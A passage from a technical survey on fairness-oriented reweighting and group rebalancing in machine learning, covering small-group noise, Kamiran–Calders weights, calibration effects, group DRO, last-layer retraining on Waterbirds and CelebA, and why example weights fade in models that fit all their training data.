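Error rates are noisier still, because each is calculated from only part of the group. B's false negative rate of 40% comes from 10 sick people and has a margin of error of roughly 30 points, so the 20-point gap in our table could easily be due to chance. To reduce the margin to 5 points, we would need about 370 sick people from group B, which means testing some 3,700 members.

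*Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes a real evaluation of a vendor's early warning system. The test set included 42 people of unknown gender. The system found 67% of the positive cases among them (95% interval 44% to 88%), which the reported rates imply was 12 people out of 18. Recalibrating the system raised the group's false positive rate from 12.5% to 29%. This added only four false positives, though the percentages suggest serious harm.

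These intervals come from the bootstrap, which recomputes a metric on many random resamples of the test set. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the method is unreliable for extremely small groups. If a model finds all five of a group's positive cases, every resample shows a true positive rate of 100%, and the interval has zero width. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) adds that metrics move in jumps as a small group grows. With 10 positive cases, the false negative rate can change only in steps of 10 percentage points.

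Noise also makes models look less fair than they are. Suppose we test a model on 50 people from each of two groups, and its true accuracy is 80% for both. The standard error of the difference is 8 points, so we would see a gap of about 6 points on average. With ten such groups, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 71%. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that several common summaries of disparity are biased upward in this way, and points out that developers may give up more accuracy than necessary to remove gaps that are partly noise.

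### A simulation with different base rates

Simulation avoids the noise problem, because researchers can generate as much data as they like. Ionescu and colleagues used it to find out which group is made worse off by Kamiran–Calders weights, which make group and label independent in the training data. In each of 3,000 runs, they generated 10,000 records, trained models on 7,000 and tested them on the other 3,000. Each person's outcome depended on three features and on group membership. The features had the same distribution in both groups, and every label was correct.

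In the six conditions, group A made up either 20% or 50% of the data and had a base rate of about 7%, 10% or 13.5%. Group B's base rate was always 10%. In each condition, the researchers trained six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, with and without the weights, and flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 50%.

Reweighting improved the parity metrics, but when group A was a minority with the higher base rate, it narrowed the gap in false negative rates mainly by raising A's rate. Logistic regression without weights missed a smaller share of A's cases than of B's, and the weights reduced this gap from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. A's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, which is about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group and accounts for 74% of the narrowing. B's rate fell by only about 2 points.

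Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. In a population of 10,000, with 2,000 people in A and 8,000 in B, reweighting causes about 16 more missed cases and 14 fewer false alarms in A, and about 17 fewer missed cases and 17 more false alarms in B. These errors nearly cancel because the people whose predictions change have a risk close to 50%, so about half of them are positive. In effect, reweighting moves 16 or 17 missed cases from B to A, which is a quarter of B's size.

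The effect was smaller when the group with the higher base rate was larger:

| Size of the group with the higher base rate | Rise in its false negative rate (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowing due to this rise | Shift in its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data | 6.1 | 82 | 74% | −0.26 |
| 50% of the data | 3.6 to 5.3 | 48 to 53 | 42% | −0.16 to −0.18 |
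| 80% of the data | 2.0 | 20 | 15% | −0.07 |

These results are for logistic regression. When the minority had the higher base rate, the rise was between 3.9 and 6.2 points across the six classifiers. The decision tree had almost no gap in this condition before reweighting, and reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points against the minority.

### Why the smaller group pays more

The last column of the table explains the others. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Kamiran–Calders weights multiply the positives in group g by P(Y=1)/P(Y=1|g) and the negatives by P(Y=0)/P(Y=0|g), where Y is the label. Among people in the group with the same features, the odds of a positive label are therefore multiplied by the ratio of these two weights. Taking logarithms gives the change in everyone's log-odds:

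shift = logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1|g).

A logistic regression with group membership as an input can fit this shift exactly. Each group's predictions move from that group's base rate towards the overall base rate. The overall rate is an average weighted by group size, so it is closer to the larger group's rate than to the smaller group's.

For the minority with a base rate of 13.5%, the overall rate is 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 10.7%. The logits are −2.12 for 10.7% and −1.86 for 13.5%, so the shift is −0.26. For the majority in the same data, it is +0.07. A shift of −0.26 multiplies the odds by 0.77, so a member of the minority needs a true risk of about 57% to get a predicted risk of 50%, while a member of the majority needs a true risk of 48%. Reweighting has unintentionally given the two groups different thresholds.

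The formula also explains why the weights only halved the difference in positive predictions, from 4.1 points to 2.1. In the simulation, belonging to group A added 0.7 to a person's log-odds. The log-odds of the two base rates differ by only 0.34, because the other features make people's risks vary widely, and averaging over that variation shrinks the effect of group. The weights remove 0.34 of the 0.7, or about half.

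The shift can be much larger than in these simulations. In our running example, the base rates are 30% in A and 10% in B, and the overall rate is 28%, so the shift is −0.10 for A and +1.25 for B. The shift for B multiplies the odds by 3.5, so a member of B with a true risk of 22% gets a predicted risk of 50%. Because the small group has the lower base rate in this example, reweighting gives it fewer missed cases and many more false alarms.

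Group-balanced weights cause no such shift, because positives and negatives within a group have the same weight. The downside that Ionescu and colleagues measured comes from removing the link between group and label, not from giving a small group more influence.

A more general result suggests that any efficient method of achieving demographic parity places more of the burden on small groups. In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) consider an ideal classifier that is given each person's true risk and group. It minimizes weighted error while keeping the difference between the groups' positive prediction rates below a set limit. They prove that the best rule raises the threshold for the group that would otherwise be flagged more often and lowers it for the other. Each change equals a common factor divided by the group's share of the population. With shares of 20% and 80%, the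 smaller group's threshold moves four times as far, close to the ratio of the shifts in the simulation.

Changing the decision for one person changes the rate of positive predictions by 0.05 percentage points in a group of 2,000, but by only 0.0125 percentage points in a group of 8,000. Changing decisions in the smaller group therefore closes the gap with fewer errors overall, so a method that minimises total error will mostly change that group's decisions.

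### When the shift does good

The same mechanism helps a small group with a lower base rate. When group A was a minority with a base rate of 7%, reweighting reduced its false negative rate by 11.2 points and raised the majority's by 2.0. The gap between the groups' rates fell from 15.8 points to 2.6. Whether this is worth the extra missed cases in the majority depends on how the model is used.

The case for reweighting is strongest when the recorded base rates are wrong. Suppose 30% of the people in each group are sick, but doctors diagnose only a third of the sick people in B. B's recorded base rate is then 10%, and an ordinary model learns to underestimate the risk for everyone in the group. The weights move B's average predicted risk back up to about 28%, close to the true rate. But they would make the same change if B's true rate were 10%, because they depend only on the recorded counts.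 Determining which case applies requires evidence from outside the dataset.

Postpartum depression shows how hard this can be. In *Preparing for the bedside*, researchers developing a model for clinical use judged that the rates in their hospital's records probably reflected who got treatment rather than who was ill. Women from racial and ethnic minorities in the US are less likely to receive screening and treatment, so diagnoses may undercount their cases.

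Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, trained models to predict screening results rather than diagnoses, using data on 19,430 patients from a Los Angeles hospital that screens every patient after a live birth. By this measure, minority patients had higher rates of depression than non-Hispanic white patients. Without reweighting, the models flagged minority patients 24 percentage points more often and had a false negative rate 18 points lower for them. Kamiran–Calders weights reduced both differences to about 2 points.

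Despite the apparent success on both metrics, the weights favoured the positive cases of white patients, who were among the least likely to screen positive. Wong and colleagues warn that this may bring back bias against the patients whose depression the health system already tends to miss. If the labels had been diagnoses, the same weights could have moved the predictions the other way.

Weights can also create a gap where none existed. In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, researchers weighted patients by language group although the model had shown no bias by language. The true positive rate for patients who did not speak English, divided by the rate for those who did, went from 0.91 to 1.35, and the same ratio for false positive rates went from 0.84 to 0.29. Weights balance only the attributes used to compute them, and weighting by neighbourhood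 deprivation reduced the bias related to deprivation but increased the bias related to race.

The simulation left out several of these complications, since its labels were always correct, its two groups had the same distribution of features, and it included only one sensitive attribute. The log-odds formula is exact only for large samples and a correctly specified logistic regression without a penalty on its coefficients. The effect on accuracy also depends on the threshold. Doctors often act on risks well below 50%, and at a threshold of 10% the people affected by the shift would have risks of about 10 to 13%. Each extra missed case would then come with about eight fewer false alarms, so accuracy would rise in the group whose cases the model was missing.

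### What rebalancing does to predicted risks

Many uses of a model depend on the predicted risks themselves. A patient deciding about surgery needs to know whether the chance of cancer is 10% or 30%, and any weighting that changes the share of positives in a group will distort that figure.

Researchers have studied this most closely for a related practice, balancing the outcomes instead of the groups so that half of the training examples are positive. By the same log-odds argument, balancing raises the base rate to 50%, whose logit is zero, so it adds −logit P(Y=1) to everyone's log-odds.

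van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested the practice on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours. In the training data, 19.2% of the tumours were malignant. They measured calibration by the intercept, the constant that one would have to add to the model's log-odds to correct its average prediction. Without balancing, it was 0.06 for standard logistic regression. With undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, it was between −1.32 and −1.50, and the formula predicts −1.44. For a woman with a true risk of 10%, a shift of that size produces a predicted risk of 32%.

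Balancing did not help the models distinguish malignant from benign tumours. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every version. At a threshold of 50%, the unbalanced models found only about 30% of the cancers, while the balanced models found around 70%. The unbalanced models also found around 70% at a threshold of 19.2%. If doctors had referred every woman with a predicted risk above 30% to a specialist, using the balanced models would have been worse than referring nobody, given the weight that a 30% threshold implies for an unnecessary referral.

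*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and a wider range of models. Balancing changed the AUC by 0.01 or less on average, usually for the worse. It also raised the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, by 0.03 to 0.08 (lower is better).

In their data on undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, oversampling left the AUC of one model at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. Giving everyone the same risk of 4% would have produced a better score, 0.038. AUC clearly improved in only one case, from 0.88 to 0.91, when they used undersampling to predict low blood sugar in intensive care, but the model's Brier score became seven times as high.

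Recalibration can repair only some of this. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, adding a constant to the log-odds restored the average risk in almost every setting, but SMOTE also made the predictions too extreme, which a constant can't correct. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which standard recalibration did not fully fix several kinds of balanced models. Andersen and colleagues tested only complete balancing, so milder versions may do less harm.

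With Kamiran–Calders weights, the distortion differs by group. In our running example, a typical member of B with a true risk of 10% and a member of A with a true risk of 30% both get a predicted risk of 28%. Correcting these predictions requires subtracting 1.25 from the log-odds for B and adding 0.10 for A, so no single constant works for both. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, a single correction curve for all patients improved calibration overall but widened the differences in calibration between groups. Anyone who recalibrates a reweighted model should therefore do so separately for each group, if there is enough data.

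Giving a group more weight doesn't have to harm calibration. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* tested GroupDRO, which puts more weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss. For Black patients, a measure of calibration error fell from 0.52 to 0.30. Calibration became slightly worse for white and Asian patients, and slightly better overall. This fits the log-odds argument, since GroupDRO gives everyone in a group the same weight and so leaves the group's outcome rate unchanged.

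### A threshold for each group

If reweighting works partly by changing the groups' thresholds, developers could instead choose the thresholds directly, as Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. The developer trains an ordinary model, applies it to a separate set of people with known outcomes, and finds the threshold in each group that gives the desired false negative rate. Equalized odds is harder to achieve because both the false negative and false positive rates must match across groups, and a single threshold per group can't always do that. The developer may have to choose at random between two thresholds for some people.

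An advantage of group-specific thresholds is that the developer can decide which group gets the additional errors. In the condition with a high-prevalence minority, the model missed 30.7% of A's cases and about 41% of B's. A developer could keep A's threshold at 50% and lower B's until its false negative rate was also 30.7%. B would have more false alarms, but the model would miss no more of A's cases, and the predicted risks would remain calibrated. Ionescu and colleagues suggest group-specific thresholds for equalizing error rates, though they did not test them.

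With these thresholds, two people with the same risk can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. Lowering a group's threshold also means that a smaller share of its flagged members are truly positive, as Yang and colleagues prove for their ideal classifier. In medicine, this leads to more unnecessary tests. In lending, where a positive prediction means approving a loan, more loans go to people who will default and damage their credit record.

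The method also requires knowing each person's group when making the decision, and the law sometimes forbids using that information. Yang and colleagues point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from making race or gender an explicit factor in their decisions. A developer can still train a model to satisfy a parity metric without using group as an input, but the results are harder to predict. The best such rule raises the threshold for people whose features are typical of the favoured group and lowers it for people whose features are typical of the disadvantaged group. This hurts some members of the disadvantaged group, because their features resemble those of the favoured group. Yang and colleagues show that both groups can end up with fewer positive decisions, or both with more, depending on how the features are distributed.

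Small groups also make thresholds hard to set, because the developer has to estimate each one from data. With 10 sick people in group B, a false negative rate of 20% means putting the threshold between the second- and third-lowest of their predicted risks, so one unusual patient can move it a long way.

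## What balancing achieves on standard tests

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from a few public datasets with a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Each group is a combination of label and spurious feature, and researchers compare methods by worst-group accuracy. Balancing has raised worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points in some comparisons and by less than 5 in others.

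### Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to control the spurious feature, the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. About 95% of each kind appear on the matching background in the training set, compared with half in the test set.

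On CelebA, the model has to say whether the celebrity in a photograph is blond. The spurious feature is gender, because 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the group sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
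| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* that a model that looked only at the background would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. It would get every waterbird on land wrong, but those 56 images make up only 1.2% of the training loss. A large network can also reduce that loss by memorising the 56 images, without learning to recognise waterbirds on land in general. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary networks classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. On test images, their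 average accuracy was 97.3%, but their accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

### More weight for the group with the highest loss

Balanced weights stay fixed throughout training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts them as it goes, with the aim of making the highest of the groups' average losses as low as possible. Sagawa and colleagues gave it a practical training procedure:

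1. Start with the same weight q for every group.
2. Pick a group at random, draw one of its examples and compute the loss.
3. Multiply that group's q by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Move the parameters along the example's gradient, with a step proportional to the group's q. Then return to step 2.

In our toy problem, θ = −0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 for group A and 3.24 for group B. With η = 0.1, one draw from each group at about this θ multiplies A's weight by 1.004 and B's by 1.38, so the weights go from 50:50 to 42:58. Over many steps, θ settles at 0, where the losses are equal. Group-balanced weights also give θ = 0.

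Balanced weights and group DRO give different results when one group is harder to predict. Suppose B's values are scattered around +1 with a variance of 1, which adds 1 to B's average loss whatever θ is. Balanced weights still give θ = 0, with a loss of 1 for A and 2 for B. Group DRO moves θ to 0.25, where both losses are about 1.56. A's loss rises by more than B's falls, because no weight can remove the noise in B.

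Fixed weights of 0.375 and 0.625 would also have given θ = 0.25. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist whenever the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first. Neural network losses are not convex, so such weights may not exist. In the paper's counterexample, group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

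The researchers compared group DRO with ordinary training and with sampling every group equally often. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%, in the same order. Equal sampling achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ordinary training on both datasets. Average accuracy fell by about 2 points with equal sampling and by 2 to 3.5 points with group DRO.

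Equal sampling did not help on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal sampling and 77.7% with group DRO. Equal sampling seems to have emphasised the rarest group too much and made the model worse on the others.

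Group DRO also needed very short training or a strong penalty on large parameters to get these results. Without either, it scored 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ordinary training, because the networks fitted every training example. On Waterbirds it gained another 6 points from an adjustment that adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. The adjustment compensates for the larger drop from training to test accuracy in small groups (15.4 points in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 in the largest).

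### Plain balancing against the more complex methods

By 2021, researchers had proposed many elaborate methods for raising worst-group accuracy. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether these methods did better than simple balancing. They tried 50 random settings of each method on each dataset and ran each setting five times.

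The elaborate methods were group DRO and Just Train Twice, which trains one model briefly and then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. The simple methods were undersampling and balanced sampling, either by label or by group. In the fourth dataset, CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions an identity, such as being female or Muslim. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

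| Method | Group labels used in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Undersampling by label | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Balanced sampling by label | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Undersampling by group | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
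| Balanced sampling by group | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Among the three methods that use group labels in training, the differences were statistically significant only on MultiNLI, where group DRO was clearly the best. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude for that dataset. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain a negation, so the spurious feature is a minor problem, and undersampling to remove it discards more than 95% of the data.

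On Waterbirds, undersampling by group had the highest score, although it kept only 224 images, 56 from each group. On CelebA it kept 5,548 of 162,770 images. Such small training sets can be enough because these networks had already learned general visual features from a much larger collection of photographs. The results may also mean, as Idrissi and colleagues say, that the tests are too easy.

The table also gives reason not to overestimate the benefit of balancing. Ordinary training scored 79.7% on CelebA here, compared with 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. The most likely reason is that the experiments in the table searched much more widely for good settings and chose those with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples for comparing models. Against this stronger baseline, balancing by group added 4 to 6 points on CelebA and 2 to 4 on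 Waterbirds.

### Retraining only the last layer

In a neural network that classifies images, the layers before the last turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer weights these to make a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network trained in the ordinary way learns good features for the birds but gives too much weight to the background features.

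They showed this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained on Waterbirds-style data went from 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the original images to 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

This suggests retraining only the last layer. The developer trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then discards the last layer and fits a new one to held-out images, with equally many from each group. This takes little computation, because fitting the new layer is just a logistic regression, and only the held-out images need group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about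 as high as with group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both.

Some of the gain on Waterbirds may come from new data, since the held-out images include 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has only 56. That can't explain the gain on CelebA, where the held-out set has 182 blond men and the training set 1,387. The method needs useful features. In artificial images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, a digit that always matched the label could prevent the network from learning enough about the vehicles.

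*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported the more surprising result that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out set was not balanced by group. To explain this, Hill and colleagues first suspected that ordinary training makes the features of all training examples with the same label nearly identical and dominated by the large groups, but does not do this to held-out examples. Their measurements showed that the features did not become nearly identical over a normal length of training.

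They then varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was less balanced. The retrained networks performed much like networks trained from the start on data with the held-out set's ratio.

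This explains the earlier result. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from a validation set that was better balanced than the training data. On CelebA and CivilComments, the way the labels were balanced had damaged the original networks, which left more room for improvement.

### Balancing schemes that deteriorate during training

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes by undersampling, balanced sampling or weighting, without using group labels. They trained for longer than usual and did not stop at the best moment. With balanced sampling and with weighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell as training went on, until it was no better than without balancing.

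Hill and colleagues later found the same collapse on these two datasets when they balanced by group. When they weighted by group, performance also collapsed on MultiNLI and fell slightly on Waterbirds. The likely cause is overfitting to the few examples that training uses most. One pass of group-balanced sampling through CelebA draws each blond man about 29 times, while more than half of the non-blond people never appear. An and colleagues' argument for resampling over reweighting concerned noisy training steps and does not address this kind of repetition.

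Stopping early can prevent the collapse, but the developer has to know when to stop. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues and by Hill and colleagues, undersampling by group continued to perform well during long training. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2023) offers a theoretical reason for linear classifiers, based on the most extreme examples in the data. A larger group tends to contain more of these examples, which can push the boundary between the labels towards the smaller group. Making the groups equal in size removes that advantage.

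Undersampling by label is riskier because its effect depends on which label the small group has. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so balancing the labels discards about 70% of the landbirds. This cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, balancing the labels discards only non-blond people, so all the blond men stay and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. Undersampling by label worked better there than the other two schemes.

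LaBonte and colleagues also tried a compromise that discards some examples of the larger label and samples the rest to balance the labels. It beat all three standard schemes on Waterbirds and CivilComments. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* used a similar compromise for two sets of handwritten digits where neither undersampling nor weighting suited the smallest groups.

LaBonte and colleagues found that even with balanced labels, a minority group's features were consistently spread more widely than those of the majority group with the same label. They measured spread by the largest eigenvalue of each group's covariance matrix, which is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most. A wider spread could put more of a group's examples on the wrong side of the boundary. The researchers describe it as a possible source of the gap in accuracy but have not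 shown that it is the cause.

### Whether equal shares are the best target

Most of these methods aim to draw equally from every group, but a developer can also favour the small groups. Weighting each example by one divided by the size of its group gives every group an equal share of the draws, and raising those weights to a power above 1 gives smaller groups a larger share. On Waterbirds, a power of 1.5 would take 52% of the draws from waterbirds on land and 7% from landbirds on land. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land would then appear about 45 times per pass, compared with 21 times under equal shares, and this repetition increases the risk of overfitting.

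Giving small groups extra weight helped group DRO, but only up to a point. Sagawa and colleagues varied the constant C in their adjustment for group size on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest at C = 2. At C = 4, the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as Hill and colleagues brought the groups in the held-out set closer to equal size. They cite other work that found the best mix for this dataset has more examples from the large groups than an equal split would.

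Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, used a mathematical model in which each example has one set of features that depends on the label and another that depends on the spurious attribute, both with normally distributed noise. They calculated the average of the groups' accuracies for 117,649 training mixes. Equal shares of the four groups gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%.

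Some very unequal mixes do exactly as well as equal shares in this model. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 80% of each kind are on land. The groups then have shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, but the background is independent of the label, so the best classifier ignores it and again scores 92.1%. Breaking the link between label and background is what matters here, and Kamiran–Calders weights likewise break the link between label and group.

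Pan and colleagues use the slope of the accuracy formula to work out which change in the training mix would help most, which could save a lot of work when collecting data. The best change is often not a step towards equal shares, and their experiments with images and text support this. But the formula assumes that the model has learned the best classifier for its training mix, so it leaves out the errors that come from having only 56 examples of a group.

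### When group labels are missing

Group labels are often expensive to collect, and for sensitive attributes they may be impossible to get. The simplest substitute is to balance by class instead of by group. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, retraining the last layer on class-balanced data achieved 94% of the worst-group accuracy of the group-balanced version, averaged over four datasets, compared with 76% without class balancing.

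Other methods guess which examples belong to small groups from the mistakes of an ordinary model. Qiu and colleagues retrain the last layer on held-out examples with weights proportional to

exp(−γ p) / n_y,

where p is the probability that the first model gave to the correct label, n_y is the number of held-out examples with that label, and γ is a constant. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 34 times as much as one with the same label and p = 0.9. On Waterbirds, this brought the total weight of every group to between 15% and 31%, although the smallest group has only 1% of the training images.

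*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) also infers the small groups. In a single run on one dataset, Waterbirds, rebalancing on the inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The method flagged about twice as many images as the small groups contain, but this did little harm because extra weight on an easy image has little effect. Methods that look for mistakes also give large weights to examples with wrong labels, since these look like mistakes too. Waterbirds is known to contain some wrong labels.

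Group DRO can greatly improve worst-group accuracy even when the group labels are only approximate. Sagawa and colleagues ran it on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

But almost all of these methods still use group labels to choose their settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Ordinary training and group DRO differed by only 7 points on average, so group labels for a validation set may help more than a better training method. A developer who can get only a few group labels should probably use them for validation, or for a balanced set to retrain the last layer.

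### What the tests leave out

In these tests, the researchers know the spurious feature in advance. On Waterbirds, they also have a validation set with many more examples of the rare groups than random sampling would provide. A hospital may not know which spurious feature its model relies on, and it may have only a few validation cases from the rare groups.

Worst-group accuracy also does not depend on how common each group is. Suppose a model classifies 90% of the people in every CelebA group correctly. Among the men in the training set, it would correctly label 1,248 as blond but would also label 6,687 non-blond men as blond, so only 16% of the men it labelled blond would be blond. That would be a poor result if the label were a rare disease and a positive prediction led to surgery. Some of the gain from balancing is therefore probably a change of threshold, as with the medical models in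 the last section, rather than better recognition of hair colour.

Small differences between methods also mean little. With 180 blond men in the test set, an accuracy of 88.9% has a margin of error of about 5 points. It can even be uncertain which group does worst. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) drew many random resamples of the CivilComments test data, and the group that originally did worst came last in fewer than half of them. On MultiNLI, the group that originally did worst came last in about nine out of ten resamples.

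Finally, the link between a feature and the label can change after training. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site supplied notes chosen because they were likely to contain such mentions, so the model learned to associate that site with them. If the site later sends all its notes, the model will report too many mentions. Tan and colleagues compared a range of methods on simulated changes of this kind, and removing the link between site and label from the training data remained a strong baseline. This requires knowing which site each training note came from.

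## Why weights fade in models that fit all their training data

In our earlier toy problem, a single number θ had to serve both group A and group B, and the weights determined the compromise. Suppose the model instead has one number for each group. It can then predict −1 for everyone in A and +1 for everyone in B, so every example has zero loss whatever its weight. A model that fits every example doesn't have to trade off errors on some examples against errors on others, so there is no compromise for the weights to determine.

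Overparameterised models have enough capacity to classify every training example correctly, and they can do so on real data, as the ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds did. But many settings of a network's parameters classify the whole training set correctly, and these settings give different predictions on new examples. Example weights would still be useful if they influenced which of these settings training reaches. With the usual loss functions, they do so early in training, but their influence fades as training continues.

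### What training does when no errors are left

A linear classifier gives each example a score, w·x + b, and predicts a positive label when the score is above zero. Its boundary is where the score is exactly zero. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If m is the score in favour of the correct label, the cross-entropy loss is

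ln(1 + e^(−m)).

The loss on an example shrinks as its margin m grows but never reaches zero. Data are separable if some boundary puts every positive example on one side and every negative example on the other. Once training has found such a boundary, doubling the parameters w and b doubles every m and reduces every loss without moving the boundary, so the parameters can keep growing forever.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, with small enough steps, the parameters grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose distance to the nearest example is as large as possible. When an example's margin m is large, its loss is almost exactly e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest m dominate the gradient. An example with m = 10 has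 about 22,000 times as much influence as one with m = 20, and giving the second a weight of 9 only reduces that ratio to about 2,400.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument for why weights don't affect the final boundary. Giving an example a weight of 9 is equivalent to including nine copies of it, and copies in the same place don't change which boundary is farthest from the nearest example. The same argument applies to oversampling by repetition.

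### Two points on a line

Suppose there is one negative example at x = −1 and one positive example at x = +1, and the positive one has a weight of 9 because it belongs to a small group. To make the problem solvable exactly, let the loss be e^(−m) throughout. Let t be the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. If training starts from w = b = 0 and the steps are very small, the scores in favour of the correct labels are

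positive example: w + b = ln(1 + 18t)

negative example: w − b = ln(1 + 2t).

The boundary is at −b/w, which gives the following values:

| t | w | b | Boundary | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 1.1 | −0.26 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 1.1 | −0.17 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 8.7 | 1.1 | −0.13 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.6 | 1.1 | −0.07 | 0.000001 |

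Without the weight, the boundary would be at 0 from the first step. The weight first pushes it most of the way to the negative example, leaving more room for new positive cases. Then b settles at 1.1 while every tenfold increase in t adds 2.3 to w, so the boundary moves back towards 0.

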